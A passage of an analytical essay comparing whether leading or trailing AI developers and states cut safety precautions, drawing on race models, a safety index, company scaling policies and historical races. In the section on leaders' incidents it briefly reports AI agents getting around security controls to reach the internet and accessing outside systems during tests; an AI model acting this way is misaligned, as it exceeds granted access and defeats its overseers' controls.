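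Subversion thus describes a laggard that is less careful than the leader and, when it is far behind, unlikely to do much harm. That is reassuring only if a losing project cannot cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that loses the race might still build its own system, which would affect both the danger and the states' choices.

### When the leader waits for safety research

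Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can continuously adjust how fast they develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk does not fall as the leading firm moves further above it.

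Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, which they call pacing, the laggard always races, while the leader races until it reaches its preferred distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Once level, the firms pause together if they are not too far above the threshold, and later advance in step with safety research.

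The laggard's haste is therefore part of the cautious equilibrium. Catching up increases its profits and adds nothing to the danger, which depends only on the more advanced firm. It also lets the two firms move together sooner. If the laggard were slow to catch up, the leader would lose more by waiting and would be less willing to pause.

Pacing is an equilibrium only when the danger is great enough. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, β the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's progress, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Suppose the rate of disaster above the threshold is constant. Racing is then the only equilibrium if that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing is the only one if it is above (1 − g)α, and both are equilibria in between. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

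Between the cutoffs, the leader's caution depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give a case in which the leader starts exactly at the safety threshold with a rival slightly behind. If both firms will pace once they are level, the leader slows down and waits. If the rival will keep racing whatever happens, slowing down is worth 0.340 to the leader and racing is worth 0.345, so it races.

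Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore works only if the delay between development and release is short enough.

### Danger from the frontier or from any competitor

The laggard is harmless in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a single safety threshold applies to everyone. Their other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also assumes that only the leader's technology determines whether disaster strikes. This assumption is reasonable if the main danger is that a system of unprecedented ability will behave in ways nobody has seen before. The leader will build such a system first, and a laggard's weaker one poses no new problem.

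The assumption also holds only if the laggard knows and applies whatever makes the leader's older systems safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by Carlsmith in which each developer has its own safe range, which extends up to the highest level of capability it can handle safely. Suppose the leader has reached capability 10 and can handle 11, while the laggard has reached 8 but can handle only 6. The laggard's system is then unsafe, even though the leader's more advanced system is safe. A common threshold set at the leader's 11 wouldn't reveal the danger, since neither system exceeds it.

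Some of the harm done by older technologies had little to do with who was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which began at a laboratory in the Soviet biological weapons programme. The harm there depended on whether the pathogen stayed inside the building. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the US government. People can do harm with stolen tools they could not have built, so even a leader's outdated system may be dangerous if it is poorly guarded. Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg when it was much less advanced than Waymo's.

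None of these cases was a disaster that ended a race for everyone, so they don't refute the frontier assumption for catastrophes of that size. But they show that the assumption is a poor guide to accidents, theft and misuse, where a weaker system can be more dangerous than a stronger one with better safeguards. For AI, the risk depends on how much ability a system needs to do catastrophic harm. Even after the leader has passed that level safely, every competitor that reaches it later creates another chance of disaster.

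In Gan's model, three identical laboratories must each pass through the same dangerous stages of development. In an illustrative calculation, racing laboratories face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a common rule that slowed all of them would reduce it to about 6%. If one laboratory slows down on its own, the risk falls much less, because the others only partly follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further and warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

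If weaker systems can cause a disaster, pacing looks less safe than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies. The laggard's race to catch up while the leader pauses would itself be dangerous. The leader would also gain less by pausing, because the laggard could still cause a disaster, and the leader might prefer to finish the race before that happened. The same motive makes leaders take more risk in Stafford and colleagues' model.

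*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the harm from a shared disaster can have no effect on the decision about when to deploy. Both papers treat the rivals as alike, so neither can show whether a leader or a laggard would cut safety more.

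### How the gap, enmity and the source of danger combine

The models that do distinguish leaders from laggards give different answers partly because they make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster.

| Model | Whose system can cause the disaster | Narrow gap | Wide gap | Effect of higher enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues (capabilities public) | The winner's | The leader cuts heavily to stay ahead, and the runner-up cuts more | The leader takes full precautions | The leader needs a longer lead to be safe |
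| Emery-Xu and colleagues (capabilities public) | The winner's, or both in an extension | Both cut heavily | Both cut less | Both cut more |
| Stafford and colleagues | Either's | Level rivals may be more careful than a leader and a capable laggard | A laggard with poor technology waits, while the leader may deploy | A capable laggard deploys early, and the leader may respond by taking more risk |
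| Roussel and colleagues | The winner's | Both race, or both pause if they trust each other | The laggard races and the leader pauses | Fewer pauses |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The more advanced firm's | Both pace or both race | The laggard races, and the leader may wait for it | Not modelled directly |

In most of these models, a laggard that is far behind takes no more precautions than the leader, and often fewer. The exception is Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a laggard with poor technology waits while the leader may deploy and risk a disaster on its own. Even where the laggard cuts more precautions, the leader can be the main source of danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model all the danger comes from the leader, and in the example based on Stafford and colleagues' model most of it does.

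The models' predictions differ most for a laggard that is far behind. If cutting precautions could cause a disaster even when the laggard loses, it keeps them, because the added danger is too large for such a small chance of winning. If only the winner's system is dangerous, the laggard has almost nothing to fear from cutting precautions, because it is unlikely to win. Believing that a losing laggard's system is harmless could therefore encourage laggards to be reckless, which would be a serious mistake if the belief is wrong.

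A narrow gap between rivals is dangerous mainly when a small cut in safety can change who wins. This is why the rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut safety most when they are almost level. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every advance immediately are exactly level, but none can get ahead by hurrying, so they slow down to the pace that suits them all. In Stafford and colleagues' model, level states can be careful because each has a safer way to win than a laggard does.

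Enmity makes matters worse, or at least no better, in every model that includes it. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no exact equivalent of enmity, but it includes the harm that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits, and this harm can favour joint restraint. When the rate of disaster is constant, greater harm of this kind makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, because two firms then gain less from racing together.

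The laboratory AI race described earlier can't settle the disagreement about distant laggards, because each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player. A new experiment could make any disaster hit both players, with either player's unsafe choices able to cause it in some pairs and only the winner's in others. If distant laggards were careful in the first group and reckless in the second, people would be responding to the source of danger as these models predict.

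## Whether AI companies' safety practices follow their place in the race

In public assessments, the companies with the strongest AI systems also get the best marks for safety, which fits the theories in which laggards are less careful than leaders. This is limited evidence for those theories, because the companies differ in many ways besides their position, and outsiders can see their documents more easily than their daily precautions.

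### Nine companies and their marks

The broadest comparison is the Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, how its models perform on safety benchmarks, and how it treats whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best from A to F against fixed standards, and the institute averaged the grades. One of the experts, Robert Trager, co-authored two of the race models described above.

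| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D− | F | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F | C− | No |
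| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | None | F | F | F | No |

The companies in the first three rows also made the strongest public models of 2026. A single release can change their order. In October, for example, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis named Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the new number one. Positions further down are harder to establish. The institute chose its companies partly from a leaderboard run by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. DeepSeek, which came eighth for safety, had no model in the top ten on 11 April.

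If safety scores had nothing to do with position, the three leaders would take the first three places only one time in 84. The pattern is therefore probably not a coincidence, but answering the institute's survey predicts the scores just as neatly. The five companies that answered hold the first five places, and the four that did not hold the last four. (The boundary is thin, because Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01.)

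No company on this index got more than a C+ overall, or more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risks, so scoring well on it does not mean that a company is safe. In November the institute criticised Anthropic, the company it graded highest, for racing towards AI that can build its own successors, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

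### Why the leaders might score better

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and often cannot tell whether a company is doing little on safety or just disclosing little. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence.

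Disclosure probably accounts for part of the leaders' advantage, though not all of it. The grades for risk assessment depend heavily on what companies publish about their own tests, while those for current harms include results from four benchmarks that outside researchers built. With letter grades converted to points, the three leaders are ahead of the other six by an average of about 2.0 points in risk assessment and about 1.4 in current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fail risk assessment, but in current harms they are only a third of a grade behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

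National rules may explain some of the remaining differences in grades. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud has published a safety framework, and the institute thinks their grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. But Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which the institute regards as a leader in AI safety regulation.

Meta, Mistral and the three Chinese companies have released models that anyone can download and modify. One of the 37 indicators measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is very hard once the model is public, but a single indicator cannot explain much of the gap. Open release may also result from trailing, since a company that cannot sell the best model may give away a good one to attract users. If so, open release would be one way that being behind affects safety,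 and a researcher who controlled for it would underestimate the effect of position.

Money is a weaker explanation for the differences in safety practices. Safety teams are expensive, but Meta and Alibaba could afford large ones. Founding aims probably matter more, at least for Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how the founders set out to reduce the risks of AI by showing rivals that responsible practices are possible. He says that many recruits joined because of such practices. If those recruits helped Anthropic get ahead, its safety practices were partly a cause of its lead, not only a result of it.

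A trailing company can also argue that its systems need fewer tests because stronger ones are already in use. That argument assumes that the main danger comes from the most advanced system rather than from any system with weak safeguards. The theoretical models also differ on this assumption.

Following the same companies over time removes some of these differences. Between the index's Winter and Summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in safety, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These moves would support a link between safety and race position if Meta had gained ground on the leaders in capability during those months and xAI had lost it, but the index does not track capability.

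Both moves have simpler explanations. Meta published a more detailed safety framework as American and European legal deadlines approached. xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. It also published a fuller framework, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved, three stayed the same and four got worse. The four included OpenAI, so the decline was not confined to companies that were behind.

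### A promise to wait while the lead lasts

Anthropic's written policy explicitly ties some precautions to its position in the race. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, promised a pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, replaced that promise with several that depend on what rivals are doing. Those promises remain in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

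These promises apply to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

The first promise applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

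The second applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions match or exceed theirs. A third promise, to adopt a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, does not necessarily involve delay. The duty to delay therefore works as follows once Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one.

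| Anthropic's position | What it knows about rivals' precautions | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | Makes no difference | Yes, until it can argue that the risk is contained or its lead is no longer significant |
| Not clearly ahead | Strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful | Yes, until it is at least as careful as they are |
| Not clearly ahead | At least one relevant rival is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

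The first row resembles Fudenberg and Koh's leader, who waits until safety research or the rival catches up. It also matches Armstrong and colleagues' result that a longer lead leaves room for more safety. The policy gives a distant laggard the same obligations as an equal competitor, and those obligations depend on whether rivals are careful. Being behind therefore does not by itself make Anthropic less careful under the policy.

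Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Critics object to how Anthropic dropped the original promise as well as to the new conditions. A commenter in the forum thread *responsible scaling policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but never about following it only if other companies did the same. Oliver Habryka, quoted in *anthropic responsible scaling policy v3 a matter of trust*, considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thinks that people who break promises should be held accountable. The Future of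 Life Institute advises Anthropic to restore its earlier commitment.

The second promise has an advantage over an unconditional one because it gives careful rivals some assurance that Anthropic will not exploit their caution. That could help two companies reach the outcome Roussel and colleagues call Trust, in which each pauses if it expects the other to. But the duty no longer applies if even one careless rival has a comparable model.

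The evidence required may also be hard to obtain, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Without clear evidence that nobody else is close, Anthropic is released from the first promise. Anthropic withholds information too. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. If every company does this, none can easily show its rivals how advanced or how careful it is.

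Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how close that judgement has been. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private August risk report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress, just short of the threshold of 2. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document dated the previous day concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model had not met it. The first half of the condition for waiting may therefore apply soon, if it does not already. The second half seems less likely to apply, because Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

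### Other clauses about rivals

Another part of Anthropic's policy could matter more to a laggard. If Anthropic believes the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, it may still justify going ahead by arguing that its own models add little to the risk rivals' models already pose. It must then publish a comparison with those rivals, and if the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve it.

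A trailing company could make this argument most easily, because a weaker model seems to add the least risk. But if each of five companies independently creates a 2% chance of disaster, the total chance is about 9.6%. Any one of them could truthfully say that the total would still be 7.8% without it. If all five went ahead for that reason, most of the danger would come from decisions that each looked minor.

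OpenAI and Google DeepMind also linked their precautions to those of their rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 was vaguer, stating that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

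| Company and policy | What changes its precautions | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Losing a clear lead ends one duty to delay, and a careless rival can rule out the other | The company may still choose to pause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar measures | None as specific as OpenAI's |

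InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a new safety framework on 18 November 2026, so the company's 2025 clause may have changed. Under all three policies, a company may take fewer precautions because a rival is careless. One careless company, whether leading or trailing, could therefore cause several others to relax their precautions. The policies are evidence of how companies would like to behave, and perhaps of how they want regulators to see them, but they cannot show what managers would do under pressure.

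### Leaders that weaken safeguards and a laggard that added one

The four companies with the highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's safety index are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the institute, all four have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as models approach danger levels. This fits poorly with the simple prediction that laggards cut safety and leaders do not. However, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework to weaken, and they may still be less careful than the four leaders.

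Leaders have also disclosed serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. Anthropic's prospectus described incidents in which four of its models accessed outside systems during security tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026).

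These incidents show that leading a race does not prevent failures. They are poor evidence about which companies fail most often, because they include only failures that companies noticed and disclosed. A strong agent also has more opportunities to break out of a test than a weak one with the same safeguards. If one company reports ten incidents in a million hours of use and another reports one in 50,000, the second has fewer incidents but twice the rate.

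Moonshot, a Chinese company whose models trail those of the American leaders, removed material about cyberattacks from its training data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

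Moonshot accepted weaker performance to reduce harm that would fall mostly on outsiders. It may also have had commercial reasons. The company planned to let anyone download the model, and it can't remove dangerous knowledge from copies other people hold. Many customers would also hardly notice if the model lost some hacking ability. The case contradicts the claim that laggards always cut safety, but it doesn't show that they would accept a long delay or the loss of skills their customers pay for.

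### Plans to slow everyone down

Leading companies supported several proposals in 2026 to slow AI development, but no company offered to stop first. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms they could all verify.

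In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In September Amodei published a plan that called for evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, joint action by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, and negotiations with China on safety. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), its backers included Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was behind the three leaders. Support was therefore strongest among the leading companies but also came from further back.

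Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic, acting alone, postponed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead.

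Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help develop its successors. Anthropic began with a voluntary 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

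Critics suspect the leaders want protection from competition. InfoQ quotes an online commenter who accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to become federally protected monopolies before they have to compete with Google, open-source developers or China. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies shape rules to suit themselves.

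The effect on competition would depend on the rule. A wait only for models that advance the frontier would mostly hold back the leader, because a laggard could keep using its newest model for research while it caught up. A wait that applied equally to all companies near the frontier would tend to keep them in their current order. Compulsory audits and resident evaluators could favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more sales, unless the law exempted small developers.

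A company may therefore support a rule for everyone because it fears a shared disaster, because it wants to keep its lead, or both. Slowing down alone is stronger evidence of caution, since the company risks losing ground to its rivals. Anthropic, however, does not behave simply like a cautious leader. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that can improve itself, and that most measures to control the pace must apply to the whole industry.

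Amodei accepts that a leading company can do more to persuade rivals to adopt its safety practices, but that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. A leader can therefore be the most careful company and still make the race more dangerous.

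### Following each company as its position changes

A better test would regularly measure what each company does rather than rely on its published policies. It would be particularly useful to track how long each company tests a model before using or releasing it, what share of its technical staff work on safety, and which safeguards remain switched on. Researchers could then see whether a company's practices change as rivals overtake it or fall behind.

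Suppose a company's average testing time falls from 60 days to 40 after a rival overtakes it. Over the same period, testing times at companies whose positions have not changed fall from 50 days to 45. Being overtaken is then estimated to have cut testing by 15 days, not 20. Subtracting the other companies' 5-day fall removes the effect of industry-wide changes, such as faster testing tools or a new law.

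Researchers would need to record how far apart the companies are as well as their order. If laggards cut safety because they have little to lose, a company should spend less time on testing as it falls further behind. If close competition is the main cause, both companies should shorten their tests when they are nearly level. And if companies respond mainly to careless rivals, as their policies suggest, testing times should fall after a rival releases a poorly protected model, even when the order stays the same.

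The index has too few observations for this, because it has had only four editions since 2024 and no company can have changed places more than three times. Individual releases would provide more data, and Arena already has historical rankings, which it shared with the institute. The most useful cases would be surprise releases by a rival, because the overtaken company could not have adjusted its testing in advance.

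The public figures on staffing are not yet detailed enough to show whether Anthropic's priorities changed. According to Constantin, the company recently moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others in November. Researchers would also need its total number of technical staff before and after the moves, and the same figures from its rivals. Evaluators working inside the companies could collect these figures. Companies would have less reason to keep staff shares and days of testing secret, because these reveal much less about how to build a model than the research data Anthropic withheld.

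## Whether a trailing state would cut safety more than a leading one

A company decides how long to test its own models, but a state can cut safety in an AI race for all its companies, strong and weak, by repealing a testing requirement or never writing one. In earlier races between states, those that thought they were behind dropped precautions. Leaders dropped some too, and at least one state was ahead when it hurried to catch up, because it mistakenly thought it was behind.

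### What changes when states compete

A company that loses a race loses profits, while a government may fear for its country's independence. According to *Against racing to AGI*, advocates of racing expect the first state with human-level AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to dominate the world. A state that believes this has high enmity, as the race models define it, so it would probably accept more danger than a company would, whether it is ahead or behind.

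States can also attack each other's programmes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American–Chinese race as a series of games. In the simplest game, which the two states play only once, they sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both states, such as misuse or loss of control.

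Governments often don't know who is ahead, as the American missile build-up of the late 1950s showed. AI is harder to assess than missiles because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, nobody can count it. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a wide gap is dangerous when it is hidden and fairly safe when everyone can see it. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had the skills to build nuclear weapons but knew they were far behind, and chose not to race. However, that was a decision about effort, and it doesn't show how careful a laggard would be if it did race.

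### The bomb project and a rival that had stopped

German chemists split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and many of the physicists who pressed for an American bomb believed Germany had a head start. In November 1942, after a strike delayed construction at the planned site in a forest outside Chicago, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in the city, let Enrico Fermi build the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a university sports ground. The reactor had no radiation shield and no cooling system. Fermi's team relied on its calculations, control rods, and three men ready to flood the reactor with a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The reactor ran on 2 December without an accident.

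By then the United States had no serious rival. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project would probably fail, and it never built an industrial programme. The Americans dropped a precaution because they thought they might be behind, which fits the prediction, but they were actually ahead.

The Manhattan Project also kept hurrying after the fear of a German bomb had passed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission (Europe)* describes how the United States sent intelligence teams into Europe behind the advancing Allied armies to find out how close Germany was to a weapon. In November 1944 the teams found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near one. The project still tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered and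 a day before the Potsdam conference with Stalin. The army had plans to evacuate people living near the site, but it neither moved nor warned them, and fallout reached inhabited areas. The war with Japan and the coming negotiations with the Soviet Union explain this haste better than any belief that the United States was behind.

The project took more care over one danger. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. The physicists investigated and calculated that this was very unlikely, although some of them remained uneasy until the test. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard the decision to go ahead with the test as putting development before safety, but the project gave residents near the test site less protection from a much more probable harm. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that a competitor takes more care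 over a disaster that would destroy it too.

### The space race: deaths on both sides

When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States was visibly behind. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, and he reversed that decision. In December a rushed Vanguard launch ended with the rocket exploding on its pad in front of the press, which was embarrassing but killed nobody. The first American satellite reached orbit less than two months later, on a different rocket.

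By January 1967 the United States had moved ahead. It had flown ten Gemini crews since March 1965, while the Soviet Union had flown no crews since that month. On 27 January a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not open the hatch quickly. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel.

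Three months later Soviet managers launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although all three attempts to test the spacecraft without a crew had gone badly wrong. They dropped the precaution of waiting for a successful uncrewed flight. Komarov's main parachute failed to open and he died on landing.

Soyuz 1 is the clearest case of a laggard cutting safety in the space race. The political leadership wanted a success after two years without a crewed flight, and managers skipped a step they knew was important. Apollo 1 is harder to classify. NASA was under pressure to reach the Moon by the end of the decade, but the danger came at least partly from habit, because NASA had used pure oxygen in its spacecraft for years without a fire. After the accidents, both countries stopped flying crews for at least 18 months while they redesigned their spacecraft, even though each feared the other would reach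 the Moon first.

The leader made the boldest decision of the race. In August 1968 the lunar module was late, and the NASA manager George Low proposed sending Apollo 8 to the Moon without one. American intelligence had warned that the Soviet Union might soon send a crew around the Moon. NASA's Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, never with a crew, and on the second flight two engines had shut down early and another had failed to restart. Without a lunar module, the astronauts would have no second engine to bring them home if the main one failed. As precautions, NASA worked on the rocket's faults and waited for a successful flight of the redesigned spacecraft in Earth orbit. Apollo 8 left on 21 December 1968 and returned safely.

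The Soviet Union, now clearly behind, held back. It had sent an uncrewed craft around the Moon in September, but another lost cabin pressure and crashed on its return in November, so its managers did not put a crew on the next one. They had dropped this kind of precaution before Soyuz 1, and may have kept it this time because Komarov died on that flight. NASA's decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon resembles the behaviour of the NASCAR drivers who took more risk when several rivals could overtake them. But the delay to the lunar module would have given NASA a reason to make the flight even without a rival.

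### A vaccine approved before its large trial

On 11 August 2020 Russia became the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine for general use. It named the vaccine Sputnik V, after the satellite. The developers had tested it on 76 volunteers and had not yet begun the large trial that normally comes before approval. Several American, European and Chinese vaccines were already in such trials, so Russia was behind on the measure that mattered most to regulators. It is unclear whether Russian officials privately thought they were behind, because in public they presented Russia as the winner.

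The gamble was largely a medical success. Interim results from about 20,000 participants, published in *The Lancet* in February 2021, put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6%. Outside scientists questioned the data, and many Russians remained suspicious. In a Levada Centre poll early that year, 62% did not want the vaccine. The rushed approval may have contributed to this distrust, though Russians had other reasons to distrust official medicine.

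China doesn't fit the prediction. Its developers were among the first to begin large trials, yet in June 2020 it approved one vaccine for its armed forces before that vaccine's large trial, and it soon gave others to selected workers. In September, nine American and European companies, several of them nearly level, promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. They kept this precaution despite close competition, probably because strict regulators would have rejected an early application and a harmful vaccine would have ruined the company that sold it.

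### How far China is behind in AI

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, also measures China's lag in months. Caixin Global (2026) and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) instead report percentages, the first from Stanford University's AI Index and the second from Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily, the state newspaper, gives its own account in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, compares scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

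| Source | What it compares | Date | China's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models on a combined index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Caixin Global | Top models from each country | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | Model performance | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
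| China Daily | Top models from each country | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Qi | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 47 points against 65 |

A small gap in test scores can mean a long delay. If one model answers 95% of questions correctly and another 92%, the second makes 60% more mistakes, and removing the extra ones may take months of work. The measured delay also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that models anyone can download, a category that Chinese companies lead, are about four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not.

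The gap also varies by skill. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied with a leading OpenAI model in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). That month, the British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the frontier at cyberattacks.

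The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months and points to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. China is behind on every overall measure here, far enough to matter but probably not far enough to make it give up.

### What each government requires

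China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Under a national standard for these reviews, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer. Most of the harms the standard covers are banned political content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial rights. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, and the most dangerous abilities would first appear in that research.

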